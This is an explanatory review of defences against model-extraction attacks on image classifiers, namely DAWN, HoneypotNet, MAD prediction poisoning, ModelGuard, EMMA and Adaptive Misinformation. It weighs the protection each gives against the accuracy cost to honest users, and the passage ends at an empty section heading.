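Szyller, Atli and colleagues (2019) proposed in *DAWN* that an owner use a secret key to select a small share of queries and return wrong labels for them. A clone trained on the answers learns these errors, which then serve as its trigger set. Adi and colleagues had to choose their trigger pictures before training, whereas in *DAWN* the attacker supplies them. The drawback is that honest customers get wrong labels too.

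### How the API selects an answer to change

For each input x, the API computes a keyed hash, which turns the input and a secret key k into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this number is h(k, x). The owner sets a share r, and the API changes the answer whenever

h(k, x) < r.

With r = 0.005 this happens for one input in 200 on average. The hash also determines the wrong label, because it sets how the API reshuffles the classes in the model's real prediction. If the API returns probabilities, it can reshuffle the whole vector, so that (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) becomes, for example, (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). The wrong class then has the confidence that belonged to the right one, so a customer who sends only low-confidence cases to a human won't catch the error.

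The key and the input determine whether DAWN returns a wrong label and which one, so the same input always gets the same answer. If the API chose at random each time, an attacker could send the same picture repeatedly and spot the answer that differed from the rest. But an honest user who doubts a wrong label and sends the picture again will get the same label, which seems to confirm it.

Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, so two almost identical pictures could get different labels, which would expose the false label. Szyller and colleagues therefore apply a mapping μ before hashing, designed so that μ(x) = μ(x + δ) for a small change δ, and use h(k, μ(x)) in the rule. They tested such a mapping only on handwritten digits. In their other experiments μ left the input unchanged, so those results don't show how well DAWN handles near-duplicates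 of photographs. *DynaMarks* (2022), which proposes a competing watermark, criticizes DAWN for not protecting against an attacker who sends several similar images, only one of which gets a false label.

A mapping that works would also concentrate the errors. A fixed camera that sends nearly the same view all day might get a correct label every time or a wrong one every time.

### The ownership test

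The owner keeps the altered inputs and their false labels, and registers a timestamped commitment to them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes how, in a dispute, a judge uses the key to recompute the false labels, so the owner cannot choose labels to suit the suspect model. The judge then queries the suspect model, as with a trained trigger set, and accepts the claim if the share of matching labels exceeds a set threshold.

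Suppose the owner has 100 inputs with altered answers from a ten-class model, and the threshold is one half. If an independent model matched each false label with probability 0.1, the probability of at least 50 matches would be about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. With five classes and a matching probability of 0.2, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the owner of a model with fewer classes needs more altered answers for the same certainty.

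The number of altered answers an attacker collects is r times the number of queries. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, used 100,000 pictures to clone each of five image classifiers. An attack of that size would yield 100 altered answers at an r of 0.1%, but if an attacker needed only 20,000 queries, r would have to be 0.5% to yield as many. The owner must therefore guess the smallest attack worth catching, and a lower guess means more wrong answers for every customer. Attackers can also divide their queries among several accounts. Szyller and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at under 1% even with 35 colluding clients.

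### Results in the clones

Szyller and colleagues altered between 0.027% and 0.426% of the answers in their experiments. The clones reproduced between 71% and 100% of the false labels. For one clone, a ResNet trained on traffic signs, the paper reports 100% in one place and 72.54% in others. Either value would be far higher than expected by chance with 43 kinds of traffic sign.

The attacker can't easily avoid the mark by stopping training when the clone is most accurate on ordinary pictures. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* reproduces figures from the DAWN experiments for four small clones at that point. The CIFAR-10 clone had an accuracy of 79% and returned 92% of the false labels, and the other three returned 98% or 99%. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits when an attacker has unlimited data.

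DAWN is meant to identify clones, not prevent them, though it sometimes makes them less accurate. In one attack on a model for handwritten digits, the clone reached 95% accuracy without DAWN and 78.93% with it. The same attack on a traffic-sign model produced clones with 61.00% accuracy without DAWN and 61.43% with it, so an owner can't count on this effect. Giving a much larger share of wrong answers may not stop copying either. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested an attack on models for network-shaped data, and it still performed well when the model under attack had a 10% chance of giving a wrong label. At that rate, honest users would get 100,000 altered answers in every million, and the owner would get little protection.

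DAWN's mark also exists only in the answers. It identifies a clone trained through the API, but a copy of the model file contains no mark.

### The cost over a million answers

If the owner sets r at 0.5% and the service answers one million different queries, the API alters about 5,000 answers. For a ten-class model with 94% accuracy, about 4,700 of these would have been right. Of the 300 that were already wrong, about 33 become right by chance, because the new label is one of the nine other classes. Accuracy therefore falls by about 0.47 percentage points, from 94% to 93.53%. Szyller and colleagues calculate the loss in nearly the same way, multiplying the altered share by the model's accuracy.

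This makes DAWN's effect on the service's answers unusually easy to calculate. The protected service gives exactly the same answer as the unprotected one on a fraction 1 − r of queries, or 99.5% here, so the owner doesn't have to estimate the effect from noisy test results, as with a trained watermark. DAWN also computes one hash per query, which takes far less computation than running the network. The owner must store the inputs whose answers it altered as evidence, including those from honest users, and some customers may not want their pictures kept.

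The same 0.5% causes a larger relative increase in errors for a more accurate model. Without DAWN, the model with 94% accuracy made 60,000 errors per million answers, and DAWN increases that by about 8%. A model with 99.5% accuracy made 5,000, and DAWN roughly doubles that number.

Customers receive wrong answers in proportion to how many queries they send. Someone who sends 100 different queries has a 39% chance of at least one altered answer, and someone who sends 10,000 can expect about 50. Popular inputs can push the number of errors far from these averages. If one picture makes up 2% of a million queries and its hash falls below r, that picture alone produces 20,000 wrong answers. An owner could check common inputs beforehand, but exempting them from alteration would leave an attacker some answers without the mark.

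### Photo tagging and medical triage

For photo tagging, a loss of this size is probably tolerable. In a library of 1,000 holiday pictures, about five would get a deliberately false tag, in addition to the 60 or so that a 94% accurate model would get wrong anyway. The user can see the picture and correct the tag, and a beach tagged "forest" does little harm in the meantime.

In medical triage, the owner's server would replace the correct or incorrect label it had produced with a false one for one patient in 200. The reshuffling ignores severity, so it could label an urgent case as healthy. One of the classifiers that Atli and colleagues cloned sorts retina photographs into five classes for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It classified 71.1% of its 21,278 test images correctly. Replacing 0.5% of its answers would alter about 106, of which about 76 would have been correct.

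A doctor who suspects that an answer was altered can't confirm it by asking again, and the answer's confidence score may look normal. Average accuracy also doesn't separate altered answers from ordinary errors. Doctors who use a classifier accept that it is sometimes wrong, but with DAWN the owner has a better answer and withholds it to protect a business interest. Atli and colleagues, who include all four of DAWN's inventors, concede that the false predictions may be unacceptable in some deployments.

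The owner could switch DAWN off for hospitals. An attacker who got hold of a hospital's account would then receive unaltered answers, so the exemption is only as safe as the owner's vetting of customers. Adaptive Misinformation instead targets its wrong answers at suspicious queries.

### HoneypotNet, a new output layer that gives clones a backdoor

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also puts the mark in the answers, but it adjusts the probability vectors instead of picking out particular queries for a false label. The owner replaces the classifier's last layer, which turns features into class probabilities, with a "honeypot" layer of the same form and keeps the rest of the network frozen. A clone trained on the new vectors should acquire a backdoor that makes it give a class the owner has chosen when a picture contains a certain small patch.

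The attacker never sends pictures with the patch, so an ordinary backdoor seldom reaches a clone. Wang and colleagues address this with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes a network towards a chosen class on almost any picture. Networks have such weaknesses naturally, and similar networks often share them. The owner therefore tries to shape the vectors so that any network trained on them develops a known weakness.

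The method repeats a cycle of three steps. The owner first trains a small "shadow" network on the honeypot layer's answers, to imitate an attacker's clone. Next, the owner adjusts the patch δ until it pushes the shadow network towards the target class. Finally, the owner adjusts the honeypot layer H to lower

L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), target),

where F is the original model and L measures the distance between two answers. The first term keeps ordinary answers close to the original ones, and the second makes the layer respond to the patch. For small pictures the patch is a square of 6 × 6 pixels.

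Wang and colleagues protected four classifiers and ran five extraction attacks against each, with 30,000 queries per attack. The clone accuracies in the table are averages over the five attacks, and the last column is the share of patched pictures that the clones assigned to the target class.

| Dataset | Victim before protection | Clones, no defence | Clones, HoneypotNet | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
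| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 82.09% | 80.95% | 57–79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.57% | 49.86% | 49.22% | 74–86% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 77.11% | 69.32% | 65.49% | 77–81% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 78.44% | 57.77% | 55.93% | 78–92% |

The backdoor worked at most about 12% of the time on clones of the undefended models, so the patch is good evidence of copying. The owner can also use the patch to make a clone fail on demand, which Wang and colleagues present as a deterrent. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, still classes HoneypotNet as a method that detects or attributes extraction only after it has succeeded.

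### What HoneypotNet costs the victim's users

Wang and colleagues conclude that HoneypotNet doesn't harm the model's utility, but they base this on the accuracy of the clones. Honest users get their answers from the protected victim model, whose accuracy the paper shows only in a plot for CIFAR-10. The four victim accuracies in the table were measured before protection.

Even the clones' accuracy is weak evidence for the claim. It was lower with HoneypotNet in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and on Caltech256 it fell by 2.6 to 4.7 points in every attack. The new vectors may just be harder to learn from, in which case users lose nothing, or the protected model may have become less accurate and the clones copied its errors.

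One of the five attacks trains the clone only on top labels, not probabilities, and the backdoor still worked on 79% to 92% of patched pictures. The honeypot layer therefore probably changed the top label on some of the attacker's pictures. Those pictures came from ImageNet rather than the victim's test data, so users with typical inputs might see few changed labels, while users with unusual inputs might see more.

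Anyone who learned the patch could probably force the protected service to give the target class too. Wang and colleagues argue that the method adds no security risk for the victim, because only the honeypot layer contains the backdoor. But customers' answers pass through that layer, which is trained to respond to the patch.

The method seems to add little computation. A honeypot layer for ten classes and 512 features has 5,130 weights, against about 21 million in the whole network, a ResNet34. To train the shadow network, the owner runs 30 cycles, each with five passes over at most 5,000 pictures. The total is at most 750,000 pictures, equivalent to 15 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Adjusting the patch and the layer adds some work. Wang and colleagues rate the overhead as low but don't report how many hours it takes. Answering a query should take no longer, because the new layer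 has the same form as the old one.

An owner could remove the uncertainty about accuracy with little effort. The old and new layers take the same features as input, so the owner could run both on a sample of real queries, without needing labels, and measure how often the top class differs and how much the probabilities change.

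## Prediction poisoning, noise added to probability vectors

Prediction poisoning alters probability vectors to make a clone less accurate, whereas HoneypotNet alters them so that the owner can later recognise a clone. The API adds noise to every answer without trying to distinguish attackers from customers, so the probabilities become somewhat less useful to every customer who reads them.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

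Rounding confidence scores is the simplest way to give an attacker less information. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested it against their own extraction attacks, reasoning that applications may need confidence scores but not at full precision. The protection depended on the type of model. Their attack on decision trees uses confidence scores to distinguish the tree's end points, and rounding makes some of them look alike. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely undermined the attack on most of their classification trees. For two others, which dealt with tax patterns and the importance of emails, rounding had no effect until the scores were cut to two decimals. Rounding had no effect on the attack on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class.

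Rounding probabilities to three decimals is precise enough for almost any customer, since none moves by more than 0.0005. But a clone of a neural network only has to imitate the original approximately, and it can learn from much coarser answers. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) rounded to one decimal, which turns (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31) into (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The best clone of the paper's Caltech256 classifier reached 83.00% accuracy without a defence and 81.76% with rounding. In the example, the customer sees three classes tied, although the model gave one of them a lower probability than the other two.

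The owner can go further and return only the top label. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, found that this lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone by 0.2 percentage points. The loss was larger for models with many classes and reached 23.4 points on CUBS200, a dataset of 200 bird species. A bare label is a drastic change for customers. If the top class had confidence p, its entry rises by 1 − p and the other entries fall by the same total, so the L1 distance from the original vector is 2(1 − p), or 0.8 for (0.60, 0.30, 0.10).

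### Steering the clone's training off course

Orekondy and colleagues wanted a defence that interferes with the clone's training instead of just withholding information. A network learns by moving its weights in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With the usual classification loss, the direction for one picture is

u = Σₖ yₖgₖ,

where gₖ is the direction that raises the clone's log-probability for class k and yₖ is the probability the API returned for that class. The API's answer therefore determines how strongly each class pulls on the weights. If the API returns ỹ instead of y, the direction becomes a = Σₖ ỹₖgₖ. The method, Maximizing Angular Deviation or MAD, chooses ỹ to turn a as far as possible from u:

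maximise 2(1 − cos∠(a, u)) subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ε.

The new vector must also be a valid set of probabilities. The budget ε limits the L1 distance on every answer and is the only setting the owner has to choose. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires the top label to stay the same.

The owner can't see the attacker's network, so the API estimates the directions gₖ on a stand-in. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best, possibly because a network with a high loss gives clearer gradient signals. For each class, the API then calculates the angle that an answer with all the probability on that class would produce. It takes the answer with the largest angle, whose class is c, and mixes it into the true answer until it has used up the budget. The probability of class c rises by ε/2, up to a maximum of 1, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

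Suppose the true vector is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and c is the third class. With ε = 0.4, the customer receives (0.47, 0.23, 0.30), and the top label is unchanged. With ε = 1, the customer receives (0.27, 0.13, 0.60), and the top label becomes the third class, which was originally the least likely.

A fully confident answer can take more noise before its label changes. With ε = 0.99, (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.505, 0, 0.495) and keeps its label, but any budget above 1 changes it. This probably explains why Orekondy and colleagues give 0.95 to 0.99 as a reasonable range for CIFAR-10, one that keeps the victim model within 10% of its original accuracy. Image classifiers are often very confident, so many labels would stay the same up to a budget of 1 and change just above it.

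The clone still learns at these budgets, but more slowly. In a CIFAR-10 test where the defence knew the attacker's exact weights, the average angle was about 25°. A step that far off course still lowers the loss, since only steps more than 90° off raise it. The average angle exceeded 90° at ε = 2, a budget that lets the API replace the vector entirely.

### Clone accuracy and the factor of 85

Orekondy and colleagues protected six image classifiers against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. The strongest attack used ordinary pictures from a different collection. On handwritten digits, MAD reduced the accuracy of the clone from this attack from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the victim model lost less than one point from its original 99.4%. On CUBS200, the clone fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the victim lost two points from 80.4%. MAD also changed the probabilities less than older methods did.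 On the digits, an L1 distance of 0.95 was enough to bring the clone below 80%, whereas Reverse Sigmoid and random noise required about 1.5.

The paper's abstract states that MAD increases the error rate of the attacker's clone by a factor of up to 85. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a factor of 85 is possible only if the undefended clone's error is below 1.2%. Of the 24 combinations of model and attack in the paper, only the strongest attack on handwritten digits has an error that low, at 0.9%. Multiplying that by 85 gives an error of about 77%, or an accuracy of about 23%. Orekondy and colleagues don't show how they calculated the factor of 85 or how accurate the victim model was when the clone's error rose that much.

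At the operating point the paper describes, the clone's error rose from 0.9% to 30.2%, a factor of about 34. By the same measure, losing one percentage point of accuracy would have raised the victim model's error from 0.6% to 1.6%, a factor of 2.7, which sounds less marginal. On CUBS200, the clone's error grew by a factor of only 1.7.

### What a fixed top label hides

MAD-argmax never changes the top label, so it doesn't affect accuracy or agreement at any budget, but the probabilities can still lose most of their meaning. Orekondy and colleagues measured the entropy of the altered vectors for handwritten digits. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and its maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits. At an L1 distance of 1.0, the average was 1.79 bits for MAD-argmax, about the same as an even split between three or four digits, and 3.02 bits for Reverse Sigmoid, about the same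 as an even split among eight.

The noise would affect customers who send doubtful cases to a human. If they automatically accept answers above a confidence of 0.9, plain MAD with ε = 0.99 would send every case in which the model was certain to human review, because those answers now come back at about 0.5. An uncertain prediction such as (0.45, 0.42, 0.13) could become (0.07, 0.92, 0.02) if the API happened to pick the second class, and would then skip review with the wrong label. MAD-argmax prevents only the second problem.

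Other customers use the top confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, which usually receive lower scores. Tang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well this works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, and random guessing gives 0.5. With their defence, AUROC stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above for budgets up to 1.5. Returning only the label always gave 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence.

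Keeping the top label also limits the protection. An attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which are the same as those of the unprotected model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a clone trained this way recovered up to its full original accuracy against MAD-argmax. Plain MAD still kept the clone's accuracy nine points lower, because some of the labels it returned were false. A defence that preserves every top label therefore cannot protect a model better than returning the label alone, and any stronger protection requires giving some customers wrong answers.

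### ModelGuard and attackers who undo the noise

Attackers who know how a defence works may be able to estimate the original vectors. Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard around this possibility. Let Y be the true vector, Ŷ the vector the API returns and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction. For a model with C classes, they derive a lower limit on the error of any reconstruction:

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (C/2πe) · exp((2/C) · h(Y | Ŷ)).

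The conditional entropy h(Y | Ŷ) measures how uncertain the true vector remains for someone who has seen the returned one. It equals h(Y) − I(Y; Ŷ), where I is the mutual information, the amount that Ŷ reveals about Y. The owner should therefore

minimise I(Y; Ŷ) subject to ‖Ŷ − Y‖₁ ≤ ε and an unchanged top label.

By this criterion, a noisy vector can be far from the true one and still offer no protection. If a defence turns every true vector into a different noisy one, each noisy vector identifies its original. The API hides more when it returns the same answer for many different true vectors.

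The ModelGuard-S version does this with a list of stored vectors for each top label. When the model produces a new vector, the API returns the first stored vector within a distance of ε. If there is none, it returns the new vector unchanged and adds it to the end of the list. Suppose the list contains only (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and ε = 0.4. A new vector of (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) is 0.2 away, so the API returns the stored vector. A new vector of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) is 0.6 away, so the API returns it unchanged and adds it to the list. Because the API always searches the list in the same order, repeating a query gives the same answer and reveals nothing new.

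The other version, ModelGuard-W, is designed for attackers who use the answers as given, and it looks for the most damaging vector within the budget. Against such attackers it was the strongest defence on Caltech256, holding the clone's accuracy to 56.02%, compared with 66.20% for MAD and 71.72% for ModelGuard-S. But ModelGuard-S gave the best protection of the three against the most effective attempt to undo the noise. The table shows the most accurate clone from any of the attacks Tang and colleagues ran. None of the defences in it changed the victim models' accuracy, which was 85.67%, 82.19%, 75.11% and 93.70% respectively.

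| Defence | Largest L1 distance | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.86% |
| MAD | 1.00 | 82.80% | 71.16% | 65.25% | 87.20% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.43–1.00 | 81.76% | 66.33% | 64.83% | 87.37% |
| ModelGuard-W | 1.00 | 80.83% | 67.69% | 62.54% | 85.63% |
| ModelGuard-S | 1.00 | 75.17% | 55.56% | 59.74% | 85.36% |
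| Top label only | 1.80–1.99 | 75.81% | 53.33% | 61.19% | 86.16% |

MAD's protection almost disappeared, although customers would still have received the distorted vectors. ModelGuard-S protected the model about as well as returning only the label. It looks slightly better in three columns, but this can't be a real advantage, because an attacker can keep only the label from each answer. The figures there are presumably lower because the experiments didn't include every combination of attacks.

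ModelGuard-S offers roughly the same security as returning only the label, with about half the maximum distortion. This benefits customers, but ε = 1 still allows large distortions. In a two-class problem, (0.95, 0.05) and (0.51, 0.49) are only 0.88 apart, so a near-certain case and a toss-up could both receive the same one of these vectors, depending on whose query came first.

The defence also provides only modest security. The best clone of the Caltech256 model had 88% of the original model's accuracy, and the best CIFAR-10 clone had 91%. Tang and colleagues conclude that with as few classes as CIFAR-10 has, no defence that leaves the top label unchanged can effectively prevent extraction.

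### The noise transition matrix and response delay

MAD slows answers because it needs a separate gradient calculation for every class. Orekondy and colleagues timed single answers on one graphics processor and found that MAD raised the average from 1.93 to 8.58 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, from 2.15 to 69.26 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.93 to 815.97 on Caltech256. At that rate, a million Caltech256 queries answered one at a time would take 227 hours of processor time instead of 1.4. A smaller stand-in network cut the delay to about 0.3 seconds per answer, still about 60 times the time without MAD. ModelGuard-W also slowed answers considerably, while ModelGuard-S added little delay because it only compares each vector with the stored ones.

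*Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMMA, which moves the heavy computation to before the service opens. EMMA prepares a fixed table T with one row and one column per class. Each row shows how the API redistributes the probability of one class, so its entries are non-negative and add up to one. If the model outputs the probability vector y, the API returns yT, the sum of the rows weighted by their class probabilities. With 200 classes this takes 40,000 multiplications, far fewer than running the network.

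For example, suppose the matrix has rows (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). A high-confidence prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.475, 0.39, 0.135) and keeps its label. The matrix lowers accuracy by changing the labels of low-confidence predictions such as (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), which becomes (0.335, 0.36, 0.305) and switches from the first class to the second.

To find a good matrix T, the owner trains a surrogate clone on the altered answers and adjusts T as training proceeds. The objective rewards matrices that keep the probability of the victim's original label high in the altered answers but lead the surrogate to assign that label a low probability. A weight λ controls the trade-off between these two goals, as ε does in MAD.

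Wu and colleagues compared defences at settings that reduced the victim model's accuracy equally. The next table shows the clones' accuracy when the victim model lost one or five percentage points.

| Victim's task | Attacker's pictures | No defence | MAD, 1 point | EMMA, 1 point | MAD, 5 points | EMMA, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unrelated | 85.17% | 80.57% | 61.79% | 69.07% | 42.21% |
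| CIFAR-100 | unrelated | 51.95% | 36.56% | 28.01% | 26.65% | 13.37% |
| CUBS200 | unrelated | 48.93% | 37.16% | 19.10% | 31.50% | 13.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 91.78% | 88.67% | 84.10% | 78.44% | 77.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 66.82% | 58.74% | 56.73% | 50.85% | 31.48% |
| CUBS200 | similar | 62.12% | 50.98% | 36.35% | 44.47% | 26.33% |

EMMA did better than MAD throughout, but its lead was much smaller on the CIFAR tasks when the attacker's images resembled the victim's and the victim lost one point of accuracy. MAD also did worse than in its original tests. On CUBS200, with the same one-point loss, even mixing in a randomly chosen wrong class weakened clones more than MAD did, limiting them to 33.50% accuracy with unrelated images and 46.58% with similar ones.

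EMMA's figures look better than an owner should expect, partly because the procedure tunes the matrix on the attacker's own query images, which a real owner wouldn't have. When Wu and colleagues tested a matrix tuned for one kind of query against the other kind, it still gave considerable protection. The numbers are also unstable. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a matrix that lowered the victim's accuracy by about 1.5 points left the clone at 32.41% (with a spread of 7.54 points), far below the 52.91% that the main results give for a two-point loss.

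A more serious problem for customers is that the comparison holds accuracy constant and lets the L1 distance grow. One CIFAR-10 matrix lowered the victim's accuracy by 2.35 points and the clone's by 14, but its noise rate was 77%, so each class keeps only about 23% of its own probability on average. A completely certain answer comes back with a confidence of around 0.23 and an L1 distance of about 1.5, well over the budget in the ModelGuard experiments.

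Since the same matrix applies to every answer, a customer with enough labelled cases could learn what a score of 0.23 means and choose a new cut-off. But if the matrix has an inverse, an attacker who worked out the matrix could recover the original vectors exactly. Tang and colleagues' criterion is meant to detect this weakness. The clones in the table learned from the altered vectors, without first trying to recover the originals.

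### Plotting the whole trade-off

Each of these defences has a setting that trades the victim's usefulness against the clone's, and a single pair of accuracies shows only one point on that scale. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, propose plotting all the points as an adversary-benignity curve. The horizontal axis is the server's utility,

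b = 1 − (1/Kn) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, ỹᵢ),

where L measures the difference between the true answer yᵢ and the returned answer ỹᵢ, K is the largest value L can take, and n is the number of queries. The vertical axis, the adversary's utility a, applies the same formula to the clone's answers on test inputs. If L is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, b is the agreement between the protected and unprotected service, and a is the agreement between the clone and the unprotected model.

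Xian and colleagues illustrate this with a simple two-class model whose answers the server distorts with a sine wave. In one case, b is 0.86 and a is 0.92. Paying customers get an altered answer 14% of the time, while the attacker's copy errs only 8% of the time, so the copy is more accurate than the service. In another case, with a gentler distortion and less informative queries, b is 0.98 and a is 0.90. The 45° line on the plot marks where the two utilities are equal. The first case lies above the line and the second lies below it, where an owner would want to be.

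The line also has a theoretical meaning. Suppose the server picks a region containing 20% of all inputs and returns a random one of the two labels there. Half of those answers are wrong, so b is 0.90. The answers fit the model's original labels in the region and their exact opposites equally well, so the attacker has to guess between them. The resulting clone is either perfect or wrong on 20% of inputs, so a also averages 0.90. Xian and colleagues compared this result with published tests of a defence that flips labels close to the decision boundary. After 1,000 queries, b was around 0.90 and a around 0.62, and by 20,000 queries the points had moved towards (0.8, 0.8).

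Spreading the same number of false labels evenly over all inputs is much worse for the owner. Xian and colleagues show that if the server flips each label with a probability below one half, an attacker with enough queries can recover the model exactly. A server that flips 10% of its labels this way would have b = 0.90 and a = 1, so its customers would receive false labels without the model being protected.

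A point below the line doesn't prove that a defence works, however. An unprotected service has b = 1 by definition, and its point can never lie above the line. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, every clone was less accurate than its victim even before they applied a defence. The useful comparison is with the unprotected point for the same attack and number of queries, which shows how much a falls for a given drop in b.

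The curve also depends on L. If L depends only on the top label, b stays at 1 for MAD-argmax whatever the budget. In one experiment, Xian and colleagues instead counted an answer as changed when its probability vector moved more than a set distance. By that measure, MAD-argmax would move left once its distortions exceeded that distance.

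## Adaptive Misinformation, wrong answers for suspicious queries

Prediction poisoning adds noise to every answer. Adaptive Misinformation, a defence that Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed, leaves most answers unchanged and returns false ones to queries that look like an attack. It assumes that attackers lack the kind of data the victim model was trained on, so their queries are out-of-distribution, while benign users' queries resemble the training data. Benign users whose queries don't resemble it also get false answers.

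### How the API chooses between two models

Adaptive Misinformation detects suspicious queries using the model's own confidence, which is usually lower for unfamiliar pictures. The API flags a query when the highest entry of the probability vector, y_max, falls below a threshold τ. The owner widens the confidence gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated pictures to the training data and trains the model to give every class the same probability for them.

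A second network, the misinformation model f̂, supplies the false answers. An ordinary classifier learns by raising the probability of the correct class y. The owner instead trains f̂ to lower

−log(1 − f̂(x)_y),

which is smallest when f̂ gives the correct class no probability at all. Kariyappa and Qureshi prefer a separate network to added noise because a noisy vector stays correlated with the true one, and a clone can learn from what remains.

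The API then blends the two outputs:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 as confidence drops past the threshold τ, and ν controls how abruptly. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch almost all-or-nothing, although they describe it as gradual. If τ is 0.70, an answer with a confidence of 0.705 contains less than 1% misinformation, and one at 0.695 contains more than 99%. If the model's true output is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and f̂ returns (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the customer receives the second vector almost unchanged, because the model's confidence of 0.60 is below τ.

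A higher τ catches more attack queries and also more benign ones. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

### The clone's loss and the users' loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi protected classifiers for handwritten digits, fashion items, CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17, a small image collection covering 17 flower species. One attack sent 50,000 pictures from a different collection, and the other generated its queries by repeatedly altering 150 genuine examples. According to the paper's abstract, the defence reduces the clone's accuracy by up to 40% and the accuracy for benign users by less than 0.5%.

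The text doesn't tie the 40% to a particular dataset or attack. The paper's most striking comparison is on the flowers dataset, where the clone reached 14.3% accuracy with Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% with MAD, the prediction-poisoning method. At that setting, the defence lowered the protected classifier's accuracy for benign users from 98.2% to about 91%, a loss of about seven points, which is far more than half a point. Kariyappa and Qureshi also give no accuracy for a model trained without outlier exposure, so their figures leave out any loss from that step.

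Other researchers have since repeated the measurement. Guo and colleagues ran Adaptive Misinformation on ResNet-18 networks against the attack with pictures from another collection.

| Dataset | Benign users' loss | Clone, no defence | Clone, Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.05 points | 99.39% | 98.58% |
| Fashion items | 0.22 points | 71.58% | 20.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 points | 79.55% | 75.32% |
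| CIFAR-100 | 1.63 points | 50.89% | 24.07% |

The fashion classifier was the only one where the defence greatly reduced the clone's accuracy while reducing users' accuracy by less than half a point. The attack that starts from genuine examples was harder to stop. On handwritten digits, its clone was more accurate with the defence (81.23%) than without it (73.00%). Guo and colleagues attribute the weak results of such defences to how close the attack's queries are to the training data.

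*Model-Guardian* reports larger accuracy losses for users: 0.92 points on CIFAR-10, 2.03 on CIFAR-100 and 2.34 on ImageNet, each averaged over five runs. In those tests a generator network produced the attacker's queries, and the best CIFAR-10 clone still reached 88.19%, compared with 94.02% without a defence. The researchers chose the threshold in both sets of tests, and a lower one would have reduced both the loss for users and the protection. Even so, the "under 0.5%" figure seems specific to tasks with few classes.

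Adaptive Misinformation adds little computation compared with MAD. Kariyappa and Qureshi put the total at less than twice that of an unprotected model, and Guo and colleagues put it at about twice, since f̂ has the same design as the victim model and also runs on every query. Training took 3.54 times as long as usual in their test.

### Whom the test counts as benign

The benign queries in these experiments are the dataset's own test images, which come from the same source as the training images and so resemble them about as closely as any new query would. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this common test "overly idealized" and point out that some legitimate queries may lie further from the training data than an attacker's.

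In a more realistic test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, honest users sent pictures from STL-10, a collection of larger photographs of mostly the same kinds of object, and the attacker sent CIFAR-100 pictures. The detector was a plain confidence threshold, apparently without outlier exposure, set so that 95% of honest queries passed. When the honest pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself, 34% of the attack queries also passed. With the STL-10 photographs, 58% did. For a digit classifier, the share of attack queries that passed rose from 5% to 57% when honest users sent digits from another source. An owner who wants to serve such users has to let most of these attack queries through. If the owner keeps the stricter threshold, more than 5% of the unusual but honest queries get false answers.

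The loss in accuracy also understates how many benign queries the detector flags. The model has low confidence on the flagged queries, so it would have got many of them wrong anyway. If it would have been right on half of them, a loss of 0.5 points means 1% of benign queries received misinformation.

Those queries matter out of proportion to their number. When an unprotected model returns (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the customer can see that its confidence is low, and a customer with a cut-off of 0.5 sends the case to a human. Adaptive Misinformation replaces that vector with the output of f̂, which may give a wrong class a confidence of 0.80, so that the case skips the human check.

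Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that attackers might use confidence to tell true answers from false ones. They suggest smoothing the victim model's probabilities, or sharpening those of f̂, the model that gives the false answers, until the two look alike. Smoothing would alter the confidence scores every customer receives, and sharpening would make the false answers that benign users receive look more certain.

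### Most false answers can go to benign users

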